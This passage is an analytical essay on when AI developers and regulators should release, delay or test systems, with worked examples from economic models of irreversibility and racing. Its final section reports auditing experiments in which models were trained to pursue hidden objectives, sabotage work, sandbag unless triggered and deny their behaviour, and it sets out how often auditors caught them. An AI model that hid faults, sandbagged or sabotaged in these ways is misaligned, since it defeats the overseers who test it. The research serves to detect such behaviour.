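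Climate policy raises a similar problem. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the science is settled. But Charles Kolstad observed in 1996 that spending on pollution-control equipment is also hard to reverse, because a buyer who later learns that the damage is low cannot immediately get rid of it. Kolstad and, separately, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that Epstein's conditions do not directly settle the matter when pollution accumulates.

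In the developer's case too, the prospect of learning can favor releasing at once if the release is partly reversible. Suppose the chance of danger is 12%, a year's delay costs 40 units, and the developer can recall a dangerous system in time to prevent three quarters of the loss. With no prospect of learning anything, the developer should abandon the system, since releasing it would lose 32 units on average. Now suppose the developer will find out within a year if the system is dangerous, whether or not it has been released. Waiting to find out is worth 88 − 40 = 48. Releasing at once, and recalling the system if it turns out to be dangerous, is worth 88 − 30 = 58, so the developer should release it immediately.

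*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a general condition under which expecting to learn more favours keeping options open. The condition is that the information is worth more to people who have kept more options, which is clearly true for an all-or-nothing irreversible step. This irreversibility effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, but the paper finds that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

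### Whether AI releases fit the conditions

Publishing a model's weights best fits the conditions of Epstein's simple proof, because it is an all-or-nothing step that nobody can undo. If the developer expects to learn anything useful about the danger, that prospect can only strengthen the case for waiting. The case may still not be strong enough, because delay has drawbacks.

Access through a company's own servers is different, because the company can withdraw it. The partly reversible release is a better guide to this case, and it shows that expecting to learn can favour going ahead. But switching off a model does not reverse every consequence. Schools and businesses may have come to rely on it, which is the kind of irreversibility Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind. And if the danger is a loss of human control over AI, the company may lose the ability to switch the model off just when it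 learns of the danger. For a system that might pose such a danger, it is safer to treat the release as all-or-nothing, even if the company can withdraw the system under normal conditions.

If harm builds up gradually with use, as it might with disinformation, the case is more like that of the toxic product. Whether to hold back then depends on people's attitudes to risk and on how income affects their well-being, about which economists disagree. Option value is therefore a much weaker argument for slowing the ordinary spread of AI tools than for delaying a release that could cause a catastrophe.

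Waiting also helps only if the developer can learn without releasing the system. The developer can keep testing it and study weaker models already in use, but some faults may appear only when millions of people use the system, and in some formal models adoption itself produces the information. At a 5% chance of danger, a year's wait that loses 10 units of value is worthwhile only if it would reveal the danger in more than 20% of dangerous systems. At a 1% chance, even perfect information is worth only 10 units, so waiting is never better than releasing at once.

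Finally, waiting keeps the choice open only if the developer can still release the system later on the same terms. The team may break up, a temporary ban may be hard to repeal, or a rival may release first. If there is a one in five chance that the opportunity will be gone after a year, waiting is worth 0.8 × 70 − 10 = 46 units, just above the 45 from releasing now. If the chance is one in four, waiting is worth 42.5 units, so releasing now is better.

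## The case for learning through use and for regulating later

A developer who delays a release may learn very little. Nobody can find out in a laboratory how students will work once a chatbot can write their essays, or what a new social media algorithm will do to people's behavior over several years. If such harms appear only in use, delaying release postpones both the harms and the knowledge of them. Opponents of early regulation add that a law can be hard to undo, so the value of keeping options open may count against passing one.

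### When use produces the information

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) imagines a planner who decides how widely an economy should use an AI system in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. If the system is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner can learn about the harm only through use. If the system is harmful and a share x of the economy uses it in the first period, the planner finds out with probability x.

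In the running example, b is 100 and d is 1100, since a dangerous system leaves a net loss of 1000. Suppose that the chance of danger is 12%, the two periods count equally, and the planner can withdraw the system. Using it everywhere loses 32 units on average in the first period. But the planner then knows the truth, and can drop a dangerous system or gain another 100 from a safe one. This adds 88 units on average, so the planner should go ahead despite expecting a loss at first. In general, it is best to use the system everywhere if the chance of danger is below

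(1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b) = 200 / 1200 ≈ 16.7%,

where δ is the weight of the second period compared with the first. Without the chance to learn, the threshold would be 9.1%.

If the planner cannot reduce use later, it may be best to start with part of the economy. This gives some chance of discovering the harm and limits how much of the economy is stuck with it. The table shows how widely the planner should use the system in the first period. The last column is for a planner who learns in a laboratory, which finds half of dangerous systems in the first period no matter how few people use them.

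| Chance of danger | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Learning in a laboratory, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 8% | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The 16.7% threshold and the figures in the table come directly from Gans's payoffs. Several formulas in the January 2024 draft do not follow from those payoffs and would give somewhat different results.)

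A planner who could learn nothing would use the system everywhere below 9.1% and nowhere above it. When use is irreversible, the prospect of learning through use makes an optimistic planner more careful, as at 8%, but leads a mildly pessimistic one to try the system, as at 10%. A planner who can learn in a laboratory has no reason to use the system just to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning requires only the passage of time, which is largely why they favor delay.

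Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. The tests are less reliable when people change their behavior in response to the product. He also points out that preparing to limit the damage is partly a substitute for learning. At a 5% chance of danger, what the planner learns from reversible use is worth 50 units, but it would be worth only 25 if a measure such as better cybersecurity halved the worst loss to 500.

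Gans considers lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, harms he says have precedents. His model assumes that the damage stops when people stop using the system, and that a single period of full use reveals the truth about the harms for certain. Neither assumption is reliable for a system that might escape human control.

### Whether the warning comes in time

The table compares learning through use with waiting for the developer in the running example, under different assumptions about what researchers find during the year. As before, the chance of danger is 5%, waiting a year loses 10 units, and half of dangerous systems give a warning after release early enough to prevent the harm.

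| Can the developer halt the system? | What a year of research finds | Release now | Wait a year, then release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Nothing | 70 | 60 |
| Yes | The same dangerous systems that would give a warning | 70 | 60 |
| Yes | Half of dangerous systems, whether or not they would give a warning | 70 | 72.5 |
| No | Half of dangerous systems | 45 | 60 |
| No | Nothing | 45 | 35 |

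If the developer can halt the system, releasing it at once is worth 70 and waiting is worth 60, so releasing is better unless the research would find dangers that use would miss. If nobody can halt it, releasing at once is worth only 45, and waiting is better as long as research can find enough of the danger.

So the choice between releasing at once and waiting depends on whether a warning comes early enough and whether a halt works. Releasing at once beats the 60 from waiting only if more than 30% of dangerous systems both give a timely warning and can be halted. If half of them give a timely warning, halts must work more than 60% of the time. If half give a warning and every halt works, releasing at once still loses its advantage if the warnings come after 40% of the harm has been done. A chatbot that discourages students from studying would probably meet these conditions, because schools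 could notice and change course. A system that hides its faults until it can resist being switched off would not, because the warning would come too late.

### Testing on a limited number of people

A developer can also release a system to a few people first. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. But in his model, partial use is never best when the planner can withdraw the system, because the chance of learning rises only in proportion to use.

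Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first few users teach the most. They write the chance that a test produces information as

(m / κ)^α,

where m is the number of users in the test, κ is the number that would make information certain, and α is less than 1. If a full release has a positive expected value to society, the regulator should allow it at once and withdraw the system later if necessary. If not, the regulator should start with a test.

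Suppose the chance of danger is 20%, at which Gans's planner would give up. Suppose also that α is one half, only a release to everybody would make information certain, the two periods count equally, and information settles whether the system is dangerous. A full release would lose 120 units in the first period and gain 80 in the second from learning the truth. The best test covers a ninth of the population. It loses 13.3 units but has a one in three chance of producing the information. That chance is worth 26.7 units, for a net gain of 13.3.

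This depends on harm being proportional to the number of users, as it is in both models. If a dangerous system could do its full damage with only a few users, the test would carry a 20% chance of losing 1000 units to learn something worth at most 80. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out the fixed cost of running a test. If that cost were 15 units here, the developer should neither test nor release the system.

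An unregulated developer tends to release too much, because it bears only part of the harm and, in this model, is more optimistic than society. Making it pay for all the harm afterwards would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risk. But suppose the regulator thinks the chance of danger is 12% and the developer sincerely believes it is 5%. Even if it had to pay for all the harm, the developer would expect to gain 45 units and would release the system, while the regulator would expect a loss of 32. The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance and adjust the charge to the developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

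Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the number of users in the first period as a test, then use the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. In their model, this achieves the best result for society without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found instead that mandatory testing or approval was not enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap. Both versions support testing, but the change is a reason for caution about which legal instrument works best.

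They say that when they first presented the work, people often thought it implausible that firms would restrict a release in order to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 before any wider release.

Their treatment of irreversible releases is less helpful. They give the second period no weight, so the regulator permits a system if its expected value is positive and forbids it otherwise. This makes the release a now-or-never choice. A regulator who could require a small, reversible trial before an irreversible full release would gain more from the trial than if the full release were reversible, because the regulator could not correct a mistake later.

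### A limit when the regulator knows less than the firm

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), written before their work on speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo also study a regulator that does not know what a firm is learning. They assume that the firm learns as it develops the technology further, and that development is irreversible, since people who have learned how to build bombs will always know how. Under these assumptions, the rule with the best worst-case result charges a fixed fee for taking part and sets a hard limit on scale.

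The fee does not rise with scale, so it does not discourage the firm from experimenting below the limit. A firm that gets bad news can still stop, as it would have done without the fee. The limit protects society from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a firm, like the earlier developer, bears only 300 units of the harm, so it would release a system if the chance of danger were below 25%, while society's threshold is 9.1%. If the chance of danger is 30% and a small trial would expose a quarter of dangerous systems, a trial in which nothing goes wrong lowers the chance to 24.3%. The firm would then choose a full release, but society would lose about 168 units on average.

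Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit, the worst case is typically a long run without bad news that keeps the firm just optimistic enough to continue. The resulting losses can grow without bound. A tax that rises steadily with scale may not prevent this, though one that rises steeply enough acts much like a limit. Like the later speed limits, this limit should change only in response to the regulator's own evidence.

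This supports learning through use, but only up to a scale that the regulator would accept on its own evidence.

### Why a company's pilot is a different kind of caution

Companies that adopt AI face a similar choice. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares deploying a system now, waiting, and running a pilot. Deploying earns money immediately, but the company cannot recover the cost of installation, and the installed system may benefit from only part of later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing at first but teaches the company skills it can use with later models.

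In one of Tewari's examples, the company expects AI to become 1.8 times as good. If an installed system would capture 20% of the improvement, deploying is worth −0.10, waiting 0.01 and a pilot 0.12, in arbitrary units. If it would capture 80%, deploying is worth 0.36 and is the best choice. More uncertainty about future AI raises the value of waiting and of pilots but not of deploying. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, says the numbers are illustrative and not estimates.

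Pilots are a sensible middle course for a company, but Tewari's model treats only the money the company has spent as irreversible and leaves out harm to other people. A bank might find it very expensive to replace its software even if the change harms nobody else, while publishing an AI model's weights costs the developer almost nothing and cannot be undone. If installation were free and the system could capture all later progress, deploying would always beat waiting in Tewari's model, however dangerous the system was. A company's pilot may also teach it how to use AI profitably without showing whether that use harms others. For a pilot to be a middle course for society, it has to test for such harms, and somebody has to be able to stop the full release if the pilot reveals them.

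### Whether lawmakers should wait too

In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses real options to argue against passing AI bills too soon. Regulators can act now or wait until they know more, so the benefits of a new rule must outweigh the flexibility lost by adopting it. Rinehart thinks it is often better to see where problems arise before regulating. In the meantime, he says, the United States has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

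A law can be hard to undo. Companies cannot recover the money they spend complying with it, and the legislature may never return to the subject. In the earlier example, a one-year ban on an irreversible release was worth 60 units if it was certain to end on time, but 42.5 if there was a one in four chance that it would never end. Allowing the release was worth 45. Rinehart's argument is strong in a case like this, where the release already looks worthwhile and a temporary ban might become permanent.

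The case for regulating later is weaker when the danger is greater. Suppose the chance of danger is 12% and the firm bears only 300 units of the harm, so it would release the system if nobody stopped it. Society would then lose 32 units on average. Even a permanent ban would be better, since it is worth 0, and a year's ban with the same one in four chance of never ending is worth 11.

The two kinds of delay also differ in what people can reverse afterwards. A legislature that passes a law can amend or repeal it, though with difficulty. If it waits, it can still pass one later, but by then a developer may have published a model that no law can recall. Recalls and lawsuits under existing law mostly work after something has gone wrong, which suits products that companies can withdraw but helps little with a published model.

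Waiting to legislate can also hurt companies. Rinehart acknowledges that it leaves them uncertain and that they often want clear rules. Gans cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law, so even the prospect of a rule can give companies a reason to delay investment.

Rinehart replies to those who fear an existential catastrophe that detection is more important than prevention, and that any rules for speculative risks should be federal. But detection prevents a catastrophe only if someone can act on the findings, and a developer may have little reason to look for harms that fall on other people. A federal law requiring developers to test their systems and report the results would address the developer's lack of incentive. It would probably be easier to repeal than a ban, and would give legislators some of the information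 that Rinehart wants them to wait for.

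## The case that information fails or does harm in a race

A law that made developers publish their test results would inform their rivals as well as legislators. Good's theorem, that free information cannot hurt, applies to a person whose payoff depends only on the state of the world and their own choice. In a group, each person's payoff also depends on what others do, and others may act differently once they know more.

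The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can do harm, and insurance is the standard example. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and one of them will lose all of it, but nobody knows which. Both dislike risk, so they plan to sign an agreement to split whatever grows, which would guarantee each of them 50. If a forecaster announces before they sign whose crop will fail, the other farmer has no reason to share. One ends up with 100 and the other with nothing, and both would have paid beforehand to prevent the forecast.

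### A test that makes a release more likely

Even with only one developer, a test can increase the danger to the public. In the earlier example, a developer would hold back a system with a 15% chance of being dangerous. The strong test flags 60% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so a pass lowers that chance to 7.3%, and the developer would then release the system. The test is worth 16.5 units to the developer, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe from zero to 6%.

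The risk depends on how good the test is. With the false-alarm rate still at 10%:

| Sensitivity | Choice after a pass | Value of the test | Chance of a dangerous release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Hold back | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | Release | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 60% | Release | 16.5 | 6% |
| 90% | Release | 61.5 | 1.5% |
| 100% | Release | 76.5 | 0% |

The risk jumps when the test becomes just good enough for the developer to rely on, then falls as the test improves. The 50% test barely benefits the developer and is the worst for everyone else.

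The developer can reply that the payoffs already include the harm. Holding back is safe but gives up 850 harmless systems in every 1,000, and anyone who accepts the payoffs should prefer testing. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 4.8%, the developer would hold back even after a pass, and the test would add no risk.

This reply fails if other people bear most of the harm, but the test may then make those people safer. The developer in the earlier example, who bears only 300 of the 1000 units of harm, would release the system untested. With the test, it holds back the systems that fail, and the chance of a dangerous release drops from 15% to 6%. But the same test leads a more careful developer to release systems it would otherwise have held back.

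### A test that leaves both developers worse off

Now suppose there are two careful developers with systems so alike that either both are dangerous or neither is, and the test gives the same result for both. The first to release gets the whole 100, and both lose 1000 if the released system is dangerous. At a 15% chance of danger, neither wants to go first, so neither releases and both get 0.

If both developers run the strong test and the systems pass, both hurry to release because the first to do so gains 20. Each has an even chance of being first, but both bear the loss if the systems are dangerous. The table shows the expected result for one developer.

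| | The other doesn't test | The other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This developer doesn't test | 0 | −60 |
| This developer tests | 16.5 | −21.75 |

Each developer does better by testing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off than if neither had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both are worse off because each ignores the other's loss when deciding to release, even though neither has misread the evidence.

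Several changes would help. If the developers agreed to count both losses, their threshold would be 4.8%, and they would hold back after a pass. If they agreed to split the prize equally, neither would gain by going first, because half the prize is too little to justify a 7.3% chance of losing 1000. If the test's sensitivity were above about 75%, both developers would expect to gain from testing even if they raced.

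### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Developers in a race can also learn about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful. In the model, a team can finish sooner by skimping on safety. More teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger in the model also grows as the teams learn more about each other.

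A two-team example shows how this can happen. Each team's capability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would be safe. The team with the higher capability minus safety wins, and it gains 1 if its AI is safe. All other outcomes are worth 0 to a team, so it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

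If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because at any higher level the rival could cut its own safety and win. The chance of disaster is then 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Making capabilities public lowers the risk only when the lead is greater than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

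In this example, even the smallest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* allows for less decisive races, in which a team that is slightly behind still has a fair chance of winning. It compares three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows them all. When capabilities are public, teams that find they are far apart compete less, but teams that find they are close cut corners on safety.

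In this model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when races are highly decisive. In less decisive races, publicity makes people better off. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the journal version by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), applies the model to states competing over a dangerous military technology. So the case for secrecy is strongest where a small lead would bring lasting dominance, and much weaker in an ordinary market where several companies can sell similar products.

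### Why shared ruin might not slow a race

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, will not make two competing sides careful if both would suffer it regardless of who caused it. Tan models a preemption game, in which each side wants to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do every kind of human mental work, before the other. Either side can deploy at any time, and the first to do so ends the game.

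With p for the chance of danger, B for the prize and L for the loss to each side, as before, the payoffs are

deploying first = (1 − S) × (1 − p) × B − p × L − I

letting the rival deploy = S × (1 − p) × B − p × L,

where I is the cost of deploying and S is the share of the prize that goes to the side that came second. Tan expects S to be close to zero. The expected ruin, p × L, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them.

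Suppose two sides are racing to deploy a system that has a 15% chance of being dangerous. Deploying costs 10, and the first side to deploy wins a prize of 100 if the system is safe. If it is dangerous, both sides lose 1000. Deploying first is worth −75 and letting the rival deploy is worth −150, so each side wants to go first. If the loss were 10,000, the figures would be −1425 and −1500, and the advantage of going first would still be 75.

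A side with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 160 / 0.85 = 188. A side that expects its rival to deploy would deploy first for any prize worth more than 10 / 0.85 = 11.8. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because both sides race to deploy a system even though each expects to lose by it. A worse catastrophe raises the upper figure but not the lower one, so the region grows.

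Information is worth almost nothing in this race. For a developer with the same payoffs and no rival, learning the truth about the danger is worth 76.5 units. In the race, learning that the system is certainly dangerous only saves the developer the 10 units it would lose by deploying, because the ruin comes either way. This happens 15% of the time, so the information is worth 1.5 units. The strong test is worth nothing, because going first is still better even if the system fails it. Waiting to learn more was valuable to a lone developer facing an irreversible release, but it is useless if the rival will deploy in the meantime.

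Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race by itself. It may convince both sides that ruin would be worse than they thought, but the size of the ruin doesn't affect their choices. It might also convince them that danger is more likely, which lowers the expected prize, but in this example going first stays worthwhile unless the chance of danger exceeds 90%. Finding out how companies and governments have actually responded to warnings requires evidence from outside the model.

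A warning could even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 15% chance of causing ruin and its rival's has a 20% chance. Going first then seems to lower the chance of ruin by 5 percentage points, which adds 50 units to the advantage. If a warning convinced both sides that ruin would be twice as bad, the addition would be 100 units, so the developers most worried about catastrophe would have the strongest reason to hurry.

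### A penalty that falls on one side only

The problem is that both sides bear the same loss, so Tan proposes an additional loss that only the side that deploys would bear. Each side would deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without a safety certificate from outside assessors. The penalty has to be imposed before a catastrophe, because afterwards there might be nobody left to collect it.

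In Tan's equations, the expected penalty is the deposit multiplied by the chance of danger, so a deposit of more than 500 would outweigh the 75-unit advantage of going first in the example. Tan sets a stricter standard, under which a racer should deploy only when someone who counted both sides' losses would. That takes a deposit of 2L, or 2000 units. Smaller deposits would still help, but Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the mechanism mainly for disasters that people would survive.

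But in Tan's description of the scheme, unlike in the equations, a side loses its deposit if it deploys without a certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The penalty is then certain and can be much smaller. In the example, 75 units would be enough to cancel the advantage of going first, and 300 would meet Tan's stricter standard. The proposal is therefore more practical than it appears from the 2L figure, though 300 is still three times the prize.

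Certification also makes tests valuable again. Suppose the scheme covers both sides, and assessors certify only systems that pass the strong test. The two sides' combined expected loss is 225 units if they race blindly and about 52 if both hold back systems that fail, so the test is worth about 173 units to the two together. (They would do better still to hold back even after a pass, as in the earlier example of two careful developers.) The scheme has to cover both sides because a developer who holds back while its rival deploys gains almost nothing. Tan has the United States and China in mind, and no regulator has authority over both.

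Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the second side got about 48% of it, racers in the example would deploy only when someone counting both sides' losses would. Monitoring also helps early on, because a side that can see its rival is years from deploying has time to be careful. Near the end, though, the slower side could rush out an unsafe system if it learned that its rival was almost ready.

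### Whether the ruin really cancels

The cancellation holds only if both sides lose equally, whichever one deploys. Tan lists this among the model's limitations and leaves unequal losses to later work. In the example, holding back is better if the side that deploys would lose 1000 and the other side less than 500. This could happen if an accident did most of its damage in the country that caused it. Extinction would harm both sides equally, but many lesser disasters would not.

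The probability of ruin also has to be the same whoever deploys. In Tan's own model, more research time makes a system safer, so a rival who deploys a year later will deploy a safer one. If the rival's system would have a 10% chance of being dangerous instead of 15%, the ruin no longer cancels, and a developer should hold back if the loss is greater than 1500. This developer's beliefs are the reverse of those in the warning example. A developer who thinks the rival would be more careful has a reason to let the rival deploy first, and a worse catastrophe makes that reason stronger.

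Tan's race is too mild in one respect, because Tan assumes the second side merely gets nothing if its rival succeeds. If being dominated by a rival were a loss of 100 units, the advantage of going first would rise from 75 to 160.

The assumption I find most questionable would be that a rival deploys whatever one does, and the result depends on it heavily.

A bigger catastrophe does deter the developer once there is real doubt about whether the rival will deploy. Suppose the rival will deploy with probability q if the developer holds back. Holding back is then worth −150 × q, compared with −75 for going first, so the developer should hold back if q is below 50%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, it should hold back unless q is above 95%.

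Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which finds that both sides can settle on restraint when the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race starts, and that once a race is under way, each side should assume the other will accelerate. But whether the other side will accelerate is the point in dispute, and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states competing over risky technologies, gives a reason to doubt that it will. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

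Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let each firm respond to what the other does. In both, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so it ruins them equally, as in Tan's model. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that developing the technology creates the danger and that a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and do the same.

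If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a long delay, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection rules this out, but it also tempts each firm to let the other stop first. When a firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, making detection slightly faster can therefore be worse than leaving it unchanged, because it can remove the possibility of both stopping early. Making detection faster still restores that possibility.

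In the second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, and when it is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion, and the difference comes from whether a firm's restraint can influence its rival. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead in secret before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, each team chooses its safety level once, so making capabilities public gives no team a chance to reciprocate restraint.

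### How much racing adds to the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier takeoff model to three competing companies. When they race, they go from the first capability milestone to the last in 18 months. If a common rule set the same share of compute for capability research at each company, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are the same guesses as before. Gan fits the strength of the contest to match them, so the calculation does not test them.

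Gan's remedy is for every company to publish its capability findings at once, so that none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real open-source releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and also help foreign rivals. Publishing only safety results would not have the same effect. Gan argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. The audits could still make the systems safer.

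### What people did in an experimental race

These models assume that racers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people run a simple race in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

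The researchers had predicted that people facing a higher maximum risk would choose Safe more often, and that attitudes to risk would predict choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. In analyses the researchers had not planned, the best predictor of a person's choice was the rival's last move. Other things equal, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. People who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

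The setback fell only on the person who took the risk, so the experiment does not test whether the prospect of shared ruin deters risk-taking. The setback is closer to Tan's penalty, and the lack of any difference between 60% and 90% weakly suggests that a larger private penalty may not produce more caution. Participants copied each other, which supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that racers respond to what their rivals do. It also suggests that one side's restraint can spread if the other side can see it.

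### Silence before a big decision

All this assumes that the information gets out. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that controls how often it publishes noisy signals about its product's performance and safety. The company can make a cheap patch that is easy to reverse or an expensive overhaul that is not. If controlling the flow of signals is cheap enough, the best policy includes short silences when the company is close to a critical decision. New results at that point would make public opinion swing back and forth, and a pause keeps it steady until the company acts.

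The company announces these quiet periods in advance, so outsiders need not take silence as a sign of bad news. In one version of the model, they can infer that the company is near a decision, but they get no new results with which to judge it. Buhai predicts that companies will publish less often just before a major release and that their published results will vary less from one to the next. Buhai leaves these predictions for others to test, and companies could also publish less before a release because their staff are busy.

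Buhai's model is about product releases and customers' opinions, not catastrophes. But the incentive it describes would be a problem for a regulator who relied on what companies chose to publish, because a test result that arrives after an irreversible release comes too late to block it. Such a regulator would need either a rule that sets when companies must report or its own assessors inside the company.

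## How much evaluations and interpretability reveal

Assessors inside a company can only report what their tests detect. The strong test in the running example catches 60% of dangerous systems and flags 10% of safe ones, but those figures are invented. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how well real tests work by planting flaws in models and asking other people, or AI agents, to find them. Their results are the best available evidence on error rates, though a developer could not use any of them directly in the calculation.

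### Finding a planted flaw

Researchers call this kind of experiment an auditing game. Anthropic ran one in 2025, apparently the one Amodei described, with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit weaknesses in how its training scored it. The objective led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing the model found the objective.

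People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it repeatedly. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with interpretability tools and a way to search the training data solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with its first idea. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted flaws, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify the flaws.

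The researchers told a third agent which behaviour to look for, and it had to build a test that could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs. Checking for a known problem is evidently much easier than finding one that nobody has described.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of targets, 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them. Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain settings, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best extra tool.

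In two other experiments, the auditors also had to recognise models with nothing wrong with them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who reviewed the results sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these got lost among the rest. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

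The second experiment, by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, was much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which models conceal their abilities during tests. Of five models, one team trained two to underperform unless the input contained a secret trigger. The team also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, which they were confident was the only model fit to deploy. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they caught that sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in their correct finding about the other sandbagger.

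| Experiment | Auditor | Planted flaws found | Harmless models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's hidden objective | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None in the game |
| The same objective | AI agent | In 13% of runs, or 42% with pooling | None in the game |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with ten guesses | In 35.5% to 58% of runs | None in the game |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
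| Taylor and colleagues, without training | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | Human team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

### What these rates can stand for

The 58% is the agent's chance of naming a particular flaw in a model that certainly has one, so it isn't a sensitivity comparable to the 60% in the running example. The agent always submits ten guesses, so it would presumably submit ten for a harmless model too.

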